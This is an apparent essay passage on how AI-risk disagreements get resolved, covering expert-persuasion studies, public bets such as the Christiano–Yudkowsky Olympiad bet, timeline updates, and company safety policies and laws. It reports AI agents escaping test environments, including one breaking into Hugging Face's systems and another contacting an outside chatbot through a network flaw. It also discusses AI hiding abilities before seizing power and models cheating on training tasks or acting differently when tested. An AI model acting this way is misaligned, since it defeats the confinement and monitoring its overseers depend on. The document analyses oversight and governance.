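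That is fairly weak evidence against the Bayesian explanation. About half of Field's participants already agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, so some may have known the idea without knowing its name. Many of Gates's interviewees, who were similar researchers, reported a lasting effect after a much longer discussion, so Field's readings may have been too short.

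The main alternative explanation is that experts are committed to their positions. Someone who has defended a view in public, or whose friends and colleagues all share it, has something to lose by changing it. None of these studies measured commitment or group loyalty. Both explanations predict that experts won't change their minds when they hear a familiar argument, so more studies of familiar arguments won't distinguish between them.

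New evidence could show which experts have already taken the old arguments into account and which are simply committed to their views, if they all say beforehand how they would respond to it. The first group would change their minds as they had said, while the second would tend to find reasons why the result didn't matter. The conditional forecasts from the adversarial collaboration will allow a version of this test in 2030.

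A simpler test would ask people to state an argument and the best reply to it before they hear a talk. If the Bayesian explanation is right, people who can already do this should barely change their views, and the rest should change theirs more, whatever their job or social circle. Researchers could also randomly assign experts to answer anonymously or under their own names. If only the anonymous experts changed their estimates, concern for reputation would probably explain why the named experts didn't. The Harvard survey was anonymous, so fear of embarrassment is a poor explanation for how its ten experts responded, though people can be loyal to a group in private too.

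## Public disputes, bets and changes of mind after events

A few people have argued about AI in public long enough for events to test some of their claims. Their disputes are weaker evidence than an experiment, because these people weren't chosen at random, and a well-known person who changes their mind gets more attention than one who doesn't. Readers can still learn from these disputes, as doctors learn from single cases, by asking the same questions about each one: what each side claimed, what would have counted against it, what happened, and who changed their mind.

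### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on a blog in 2008. Scott Alexander summarized their positions in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson expected gradual change over decades, with many people inventing and improving many technologies, as in the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few hours to a few years.

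Hanson and Yudkowsky both made claims about what happens once AI is about as capable as people, so very little that happened before then could refute either one. Hanson also predicted that the first such AIs would be uploaded human brains, which was easier to refute. Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, which counts against him. There is some support for both views on speed. AI has improved through many people's contributions over many years, as Hanson expected, and it now seems to be speeding up its own development, as Yudkowsky expected.

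Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson conceded. Yudkowsky later said that events had fit his views better than Hanson's, and a critic replied that their claims were worded too loosely to score.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano

In 2021 Yudkowsky had a similar argument with Paul Christiano, who had made the gradual view checkable by predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At the time output was growing by nearly 3 percent a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes about 19 percent a year. Christiano reasoned that people can usually build a slightly worse but still useful version of an invention slightly earlier. He gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

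Yudkowsky doubted that economic output would give any warning, because regulators might keep useful AI off the market and an AI that planned to seize power might hide its abilities until it was ready. He also thought that progress could jump. His examples were nuclear bombs, which a country either has or doesn't have, and the step from chimpanzees to humans, which brought language, mathematics and spaceships. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting for technology, whereas AI companies are trying to make their products useful and won't neglect easy improvements. Much of this was the "reference class tennis" that Yudkowsky had complained about, but it persuaded Alexander, a spectator, that the chimpanzee comparison deserved little weight.

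Christiano's prediction has a clear test, but the result would come too late to help anyone prepare. He and Yudkowsky therefore looked for a question on which their predictions for the next few years differed, and found it surprisingly hard. Yudkowsky expected life to go on much as usual until a sudden end, while Christiano expected smooth growth that would eventually become extreme, so both predicted that current trends would continue in the near term. Christiano also wanted to bet on revenue and investment, which Yudkowsky had never tried to forecast.

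Christiano complained that if Yudkowsky's view made no distinctive predictions, Yudkowsky couldn't claim in five years that the world had turned out as he said. That is a fair rule for judging who was right, but the disagreement can still be real, just as two engineers can agree about how a bridge will behave under ordinary traffic and disagree about the load that would make it collapse.

### The Olympiad bet

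Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found one question they disagreed on: whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. Christiano first gave it less than 4 percent, but raised this to 8 percent after looking at past problems and the scores needed for a medal. He later said he had overestimated how hard the tasks in his own field were for a machine. He learned this from the past problems, before AI had made any further progress.

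Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms. No money changed hands. The stake was credibility, which he measured in bits, where one bit doubles the weight a listener gives one person compared with the other:

**if AI wins gold: log₂(16 / 8) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky**

**if it doesn't: log₂(92 / 84) = about 0.13 bits for Christiano**

Someone who had trusted the two men equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal. Without a gold medal, they would trust Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky had also thought a gold medal unlikely. A commenter objected that doubling was far too strong for a question neither man had studied much. Christiano largely agreed and moved the rule about weights to a footnote.

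He also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2. He gave a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and said he would change his view by less if it won gold without doing so. A silver medal didn't count, so the bet stayed open when a Google DeepMind system reached that standard in 2024.

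Just before the 2025 contest, the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* put the chance at 45 percent. In a comment on the market, Christiano listed his conditions for conceding. The developers had to finalize their system before the contest, the system had 4.5 hours for each day's problems, and only complete solutions counted. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

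In July 2025, an OpenAI model solved five of the six IMO problems and scored 35 points out of 42, and three former medalists marked each proof, according to the company's announcement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* records OpenAI's statement that it kept to the time limits and gave the model no tools or internet access. Yudkowsky won under Christiano's conditions, provided nobody had adjusted the system after seeing the problems.

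Alexander Wei, the OpenAI researcher who announced the result, had been much further off than Christiano. In 2021 he predicted that AI would score 30 percent on MATH, a much easier test, by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic.

The medal was weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* set out what different results would mean and noted that Google's system had solved four of the six problems the year before. Afterwards, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) concluded that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Christiano had been more confident in his forecast about the hardest problem than in his forecast about the medal, and he was right about the problem. He got no credit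 for it because Yudkowsky had never given a number to compare with his.

### What a bet can settle

The same contest decided the bet described in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. The bet was with Michael Vassar, and the two sides agreed that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would rule on any dispute. The terms followed a question on a forecasting website, except that the AI didn't have to be open source. OpenAI's result came before the deadline, whether "by 2026" means by the start or the end of that year.

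Vassar had asked the author how to get people to change their minds after losing such a bet. One answer is that the loser often has a good reason not to change their mind much. Before the contest, a commenter who gave AI about a one-in-three chance of gold said that winning it wouldn't show that AI had beaten humans at mathematics, because proving a major theorem takes different abilities. Since the commenter said this in advance, it wasn't moving the goalposts. In 2026 AI proved a major theorem too, and someone who meant the remark seriously should have changed their mind then.

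Someone can also win a bet without the result supporting their wider view. One trader on the Olympiad market won a small amount by betting that AI would win gold, while expecting AI progress to stall on creative work. The trader thought Olympiad problems were the kind a language model could solve, so the medal wasn't evidence against the predicted stall.

The wording of bets also causes disputes. Yudkowsky had referred to an AI capable of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025, while Christiano had meant an AI built before that summer's contest. Christiano said he would have given the looser version 10 percent instead of 8. The difference could have started a long argument if the result had come in November. Another market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*, did lead to an argument over whether a public model would count if someone later found a clever enough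 way to prompt it. The organizer thought it would not, but offered to pay the losing side double if the same prompting also produced a gold or near-gold performance in 2026.

Nobody can collect on a bet about catastrophe if the catastrophe happens. Christiano offered a 25 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 10 percent a year for four years in a row before 2045. Yudkowsky could win only once the end of the world looked too close for four such years to happen first, when he would have had little time to enjoy the winnings.

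In a bet on human extinction, the skeptic usually pays first, because the worried person could not collect afterwards. Suppose the skeptic hands over $100 today, and the worried person repays a larger sum in ten years if humanity is still here. At 5 percent interest, an ordinary loan of $100 would grow to $163. A worried person who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction, and so of never having to repay, would agree to repay up to $181. Any sum between $163 and $181 looks good to both of them. But the whole disagreement about extinction is then worth at most $18, and the skeptic should probably worry more about whether the other person will repay. Bets like this show that people are sincere, but they measure the likelihood of catastrophe very poorly.

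### Two essays with opposite defaults

In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how companies might automate AI research and reach superhuman AI in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year, although their median dates were later. Twelve days later, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* through the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and expected its largest effects to take decades.

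*AI 2027* assumes by default that AI will keep improving and that progress will speed up once AI does the research itself. Its authors aimed for accurate prediction, made many numerical claims, and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. A critic who accepts that challenge has to say what will happen instead. Narayanan and Kapoor assume by default that AI will resemble earlier technologies, so anyone who expects it to differ has to explain why. They also place a burden on people who want drastic measures against superintelligence, because they think such measures would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

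Narayanan and Kapoor also described their essay as stating a worldview instead of defending a proposition, and gave no probabilities. When the *AI 2027* group asked them for scenarios of 2035 or 2045, they replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that writing such scenarios makes sense only within the other side's worldview. They added that readers shouldn't become more sympathetic to their view after a disappointing new model, or less so after a breakthrough. In their account, the time people and organizations take to adopt AI slows its effects.

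That is consistent, but it rules out the kind of evidence that arrives fastest. They did make two predictions about ability, that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* recalled Narayanan saying in an interview that he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. AI agents have improved enormously since then, but "fairly general" and "out of the box" are vague enough that people can still disagree about whether such an assistant exists.

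In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* group answered that the main disagreement was whether AI would begin to improve itself within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor rejected this, and had barely mentioned self-improvement, because they believe the obstacles lie outside the AI, where a better design can't remove them. The *AI 2027* group, in turn, didn't think these obstacles were the main disagreement.

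### What the authors agreed on

In July 2025 members of the AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology groups spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed. They found none, for much the same reason that Yudkowsky and Christiano had nearly failed to find one. That November they published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with 11 points of agreement.

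The most useful point of agreement concerns "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Both groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology before that point, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They can therefore argue about whether and when such a system will exist instead of about the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor think building one would take long experience in the real world, while the other group thinks companies could do most of the work in the laboratory.

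They also jointly forecast that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world at the start of that year would look basically as it did in 2025. They thought AI might match human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and yet sometimes fail to book a flight. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That last forecast already looks doubtful after the mathematical results of 2026, although they could reply that people chose most of the problems.

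As in the studies of forecasters, the two groups agreed more easily on what to do. Both wanted outside audits of AI developers and protection for whistleblowers, and both opposed letting current AI control critical systems.

### How the *AI 2027* dates moved

Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors on the scenario have published their forecasts often enough for anyone to follow them. The table shows Kokotajlo's median dates. The milestones differ, so only dates for the same milestone are directly comparable.

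| When he gave the forecast | Milestone | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 |
| Around the start of 2026 | AI worth more to a company than all its human programmers | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI worth more than all its human researchers | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | The same | 2027 |

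During 2025 his two main co-authors also moved their forecasts later, Eli Lifland from 2031 to 2035 and Thomas Larsen from 2031 to 2033. They attributed the changes to events and to improvements in their model, so it's hard to say how much their critics contributed.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave the clearest response to criticism in August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They conceded that their model's reliance on METR's time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew which time horizon would mean that AI could replace programmers, or even whether any would. Small disagreements about the shape of the curve also led to very different dates. They added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on revenue. Their dates hardly changed, but they felt somewhat more confident in them.

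New evidence had a much larger effect. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) attributed the move from late 2029 to mid-2028 mainly to faster growth in METR's measurements. Kokotajlo had also cut the time horizon he thought an AI would need from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. His judgment about the required horizon is much harder for others to check than a doubling time.

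The largest jump followed METR's November report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress there was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 percent. All of them now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress.

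One of their methods kept the old model but used only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. This is a proper use of Bayes' rule, but it relies on the model being right about futures to which it had assigned a very low probability. It helps that they also extended several trends without the model and got dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Most of these dates still depend on Anthropic's figures or on METR's estimate, which was very uncertain.

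Other readers reacted very differently to the same report. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, stressed that Anthropic had commissioned the report, had redacted the most useful evidence, and was about to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought people should have shortened their timelines months earlier and asked what they had expected METR to find. He also worried that some were now overreacting and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

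Salvaggio and Mowshowitz both have a point. Outsiders couldn't check the redacted evidence, but the companies had been describing faster internal progress since the summer, so readers who believed them learned little new in November.

### Patel and Erdil

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind that month. In 2025 he had suggested a 60 percent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040, according to a summary by the Limitless Podcast. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

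Mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or founding new areas of mathematics. Patel replied that AI research depends much less on those abilities than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, while AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes a model better, so the companies would benefit enormously from a machine that tirelessly tries ideas from neighboring fields.

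This argument depends on how much computing power it takes to check an idea. Checking a formal proof takes very little, but testing whether a new training method works on a large model may take a large share of a company's computers. Results in mathematics are therefore better evidence that AI will have good research ideas than that it will quickly find out which ones work.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, saw the same results and kept a longer timeline, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. He debated Kokotajlo on November 27 in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that within three years AI would improve itself many times over using a roughly fixed supply of computers and data, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil thought the evidence didn't justify high confidence in such self-improvement. More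 proofs wouldn't resolve his doubt, because they don't show how far AI research can go without more computers.

2040 is probably earlier than he would have said in 2025, when he appeared in an episode titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. The remaining disagreement mattered less for policy than it might seem, because both men thought that even the lower probability called for a serious plan. Patel remarked that they agreed on much more than he had expected.

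Narayanan was another skeptic who kept his view after Anthropic published figures in September on how much of its research AI was doing. He pointed to software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but output has risen moderately and the companies still need engineers. He said this precedent was no guarantee but "should be our default expectation" for AI research. The precedent is a sensible starting point, but software companies aren't usually trying to develop AI that programs better, so it doesn't cover the feedback loop that worries the other side.

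### Whether people used the tests they had named

Some forecasters have publicly checked their own predictions against events. Ryan Greenblatt had described what very fast progress in 2025 would look like and then reported that it hadn't happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on their scenario's numerical measures was about 65 percent as fast as predicted, which they later revised to about 75 percent. By November, however, they calculated that AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. They gave more weight to this second result, which bears more directly on self-improvement but is much less certain.

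Christiano's test explains only a small part of his change of mind. Under his stated rule, he would have raised his probability of transformative AI by 2040 to at most 40 percent. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that within a year, unless developers slow down, there could be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. Much had happened since the Olympiad, so it was reasonable for him to go beyond the rule. But Christiano, the leading gradualist in 2021, now gives a substantial chance to a future that would probably disprove his best-known prediction, that world output would double over four years before it doubled in one. If such a system soon doubled output in a single year, the four-year doubling would not have come first.

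Patel has changed his mind about one of his two complaints about language models. Two years earlier, he had asked the head of Anthropic why models that knew so much about so many fields couldn't connect ideas and make discoveries. They now do so in mathematics, which is why he changed his mind. He had also argued for a year and a half that models lack basic abilities to learn on the job, and he still says so in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). His forecast now depends on automated research making up for this, and no test he named beforehand has shown that it will.

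Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2025 that they were more likely to be wrong if AI came to improve itself, and they have since taken that possibility more seriously. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that their framework holds unless and until there is a break, which self-improvement might cause. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organization whose agenda begins with how to measure progress towards self-improvement. In its first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers that AI agents had written on open-ended questions. The team plans to repeat the test with better models, which is a fairer way to meet a burden of proof than asking readers to ignore breakthroughs.

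People who moved towards longer timelines, including Kokotajlo and his co-authors, mostly did so in 2025. By late 2026 almost all the movement was towards shorter timelines, and even some skeptics, such as the philosopher Dan Williams, had made concessions. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) still starts from the principle that crazy things rarely happen. But he accepts that the record of forecasts about AI's abilities seems to favor the people he calls crazy, and that the best skeptical arguments are only about how fast and how far AI will advance.

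Kokotajlo and Erdil have made forecasts that can be checked soon. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online store, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Their main disagreement would take until 2029 to settle. If AI improves explosively before then, that favors Kokotajlo by a ratio of at least 2.5 (his 50 percent against Erdil's 20). If it doesn't, that favors Erdil by at least 1.6 (his 80 percent against Kokotajlo's 50). This is a much more even test than the Olympiad bet, because either result would be useful evidence.

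## Company safety rules and laws that assign the burden

A company with a finished model has to decide now whether to release it, and governments have to decide whether to allow it. Neither can wait until 2029 to learn whether Kokotajlo or Erdil was right, so both need rules about who has to show what before a release, and about what happens if nobody can.

A rule that assigns the burden of proof can settle what people do without changing what they believe. Suppose one engineer puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a colleague puts it at 20 percent. Both can follow a rule that keeps a model in the laboratory until it passes a safety review, and still hold their original estimates when it is released.

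### Two kinds of trigger

Most of these rules have a trigger, a finding that obliges the developer to add safeguards or stop. A *demonstrated-danger* trigger requires the developer to act once somebody has shown that a model is dangerous, while a *cannot-rule-out* trigger requires action unless somebody has shown that it isn't.

The choice of trigger matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose a company's experts initially think there is a 20 percent chance that its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. They give the model a short written biology test. A model that could help would pass 95 percent of the time, but a harmless model that had only learned the textbooks would still pass 60 percent of the time.

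If the model passes, the likelihood ratio is 95/60, or about 1.6, which raises the probability of danger from 20 to 28 percent. In the table, danger counts as demonstrated at 90 percent and as ruled out below 5 percent.

| Evidence | Probability that the model is dangerous | Demonstrated-danger trigger | Cannot-rule-out trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It fails the quick test | 3% | No new safeguards | No new safeguards |
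| It passes the quick test | 28% | No new safeguards | New safeguards |
| It passes, and a later laboratory trial gives a likelihood ratio of 25 | 91% | New safeguards | New safeguards |

Two companies could therefore agree on the figure of 28 percent and do opposite things. A company that requires danger to be demonstrated would skip the safeguards unless a worried employee found further evidence about 23 times more likely if the model is dangerous than if it is harmless. A company that requires danger to be ruled out would apply them unless a manager who wanted to skip them found evidence about 7.5 times more likely if the model is harmless than if it is dangerous.

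In a post explaining a new version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" about the risk from its models in biology. The models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't a strong argument that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

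By the stakes threshold, a safeguard that takes little money or effort is worth adding at a much lower probability of danger than would justify halting all training. Neither 5 nor 90 percent is therefore the right cut-off for every decision.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy committed the company to stricter safeguards if a model crossed a stated level of ability. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model needed ASL-3 if it could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

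In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not determined whether the model needed them, but could not rule it out and added them as a precaution. Claude Opus 4 had done clearly better than the previous model on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers thought it was different in kind from anything they had tested. Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older ASL-2 rules because its improvements were modest and didn't bring it close to the ASL-3 threshold.

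Anthropic could add the new safeguards to Claude Opus 4 even if nobody at the company believed the model was dangerous. The safeguards included separate language models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model itself. They blocked some legitimate questions and used extra computing power, but Anthropic later described these drawbacks as reasonable overall.

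Anthropic said it might return to ASL-2 if it found that the model was below the threshold. Nine months later, it still didn't know whether its models had crossed the threshold. Both a temporary precaution and a decision to do nothing can last as long as the evidence stays ambiguous.

The company also said that Claude Opus 4 did not need the next level, ASL-4. The forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that in 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and that its latest policy contained no public definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. That may be accurate, but it is harder for outsiders to check whether a model needs safeguards that nobody has publicly defined.

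OpenAI has also acted before it was sure. Its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, reported preliminary evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra "may meet" that level for hacking. OpenAI had already stopped some training for two weeks. It did not conclude that Astra met the level until September 1, in *Path to Astra*.

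But some of the danger had already been demonstrated when OpenAI paused. In July one of its research models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the pause followed that escape. The case is therefore weaker evidence than ASL-3 that a company will take burdensome precautions merely because it can't rule out a danger.

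### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy put a heavy burden on the company to show that it was ready for the next level. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching that level.

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast."

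The main reason Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused and the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet. It also thought some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place. A RAND Corporation report had found that security good enough to stop the most capable government hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

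Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do. It separately lists recommendations for the whole industry, under which a developer should make a "strong argument" that its systems won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow these recommendations on its own, but it has made some commitments that apply when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

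In legal terms, Anthropic kept a burden of production but gave up a burden of persuasion. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and in some circumstances outside experts must publicly review the report. But the company no longer promises to stop if it can't make a convincing case.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now regard all such promises as worthless. The company's argument about competitors might still be correct, but it concerns how much risk a lone pause would remove, not whether Anthropic's own models are safe. Every leading company can make the same argument, and if each waits for proof that the others have stopped, none will stop.

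The thresholds are hard to apply too. A model crosses Version 3.0's threshold for speeding up research if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Lifland and colleagues' November estimate for Anthropic is a speed-up of about 1.7 times, which is a little below two but uses a different baseline. A company could carry on as before if it waited for a clear crossing, but it would have trouble ruling one out if it had to.

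### What a safety case contains

A *safety case* puts a more detailed burden of proof on the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. Aircraft makers and nuclear plant operators already write such arguments. A list of passed tests isn't a safety case, because the developer still has to explain why those tests are good evidence about the risk.

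In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes what the documents must cover:

- how the company keeps a model from learning bad behavior in training, for example by repairing exercises in which it could score well by cheating, and by checking whether it behaves differently when it recognizes a test
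- how the company confines the model, including regular attempts to break out and records of the model's actions that nobody can alter
- how the company monitors the model, with a deadline for answering serious alerts and an automatic pause if nobody does

Someone outside the team that wrote the case then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and presents both in a dissent report. The training team must respond to the report. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the training run. If a new security flaw later undermines the case, the company must be ready to pause all affected runs.

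The training team therefore has the burden of proof, and the standard is high in one respect, because a single unconvinced reviewer can stop the work. But OpenAI set no maximum acceptable probability of disaster for a run, so two honest reviewers could disagree about whether the same case was good enough. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that rigorous arguments are harder to make about AI than about aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring unexpected behavior.

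OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) extended the idea from training to release. A model must pass one safety review before employees use it in their work and another before the public can use it. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust its models to behave well, so the safety case depends mostly on confinement and monitoring. Once employees use a model outside confinement, it can reach the internet and the company's source code, so the safety case has to depend much more on how the model behaves.

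An incident that September shows how evidence can change a safety case. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, an agent in training found a flaw in a network setting and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its best models until October 1. It can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and the job pauses automatically if a model reaches the internet. The automatic pause probably matters more, because most of the delay in September came before anyone gave the order.

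### Three legal designs

Companies can rewrite their own rules, as Anthropic did. A law is harder to change, and it can give the final decision to someone outside the company.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably. The statement puts the whole burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence, but it doesn't name a body to decide when they have met it.

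Consensus is a very demanding standard. Experts on AI risk have still disagreed widely after months of structured argument, so a ban with this condition could last for decades even if superintelligence were safe. Likewise, if governments had to wait for a scientific consensus that superintelligence was dangerous before restricting it, they might never restrict it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Under an outright ban, developers would have to persuade Congress to change the law even if they could prove that their system is safe.

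The government would also bear a burden of proof when it enforced the ban. In a criminal case, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a system was superintelligent or had a listed trait, but not that it was dangerous. If the definitions are clear, those criteria are easier to test than safety. In November, the magazine *Reason* objected in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the bill would cover systems people already use. A list of early warning signs has to be broad to work as a precaution, so some overlap with existing systems is hard to avoid.

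The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, divides the burden between the developer and the regulator. If training a general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the law presumes that the model has abilities that could cause large-scale harm, which the law calls systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can try to rebut the presumption with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model is an exception. The Commission decides whether to accept them.

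If the presumption stands, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Developers can use an official code of practice to show that they comply, and those that don't follow it have to show that their own methods are adequate. They don't need permission to release a model, so it's up to the Commission to find problems. It can demand documents and evaluate the model itself, and if it has a "serious and substantiated concern" it can tell the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

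| Rule | Who must prove something | What they must prove | To whom | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 statement | Anyone who wants to build superintelligence | That it will be safe and controllable, and that the public wants it | Scientists and the public | Broad consensus and strong support |
| Proposed US ban | The government, in a prosecution | That a system is superintelligent or has a banned trait | A court | Beyond reasonable doubt |
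| EU AI Act, exemption | The developer of a very large model | That the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk | The Commission | Sufficiently substantiated arguments |
| EU AI Act, ordering a developer to reduce a risk | The Commission | That its evaluation gives grounds for concern | EU courts, if the developer appeals | Serious and substantiated concern |

The EU law is weakest before release, because it exempts research and testing on models that haven't reached the market. Lawyers dispute how far that exemption goes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets the EU law and a similar one in California. It covers released models and only some risks from models the company uses internally, but the July escape happened during internal testing.

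Lawsuits can fill part of that gap, but they put the burden of proof on the plaintiff. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) appeared on the day California announced that it had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents got out of test environments. The state wants a court to order safeguards. It will have to prove its case, and it could sue only because the incidents had already happened.

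### The comparison with medicines

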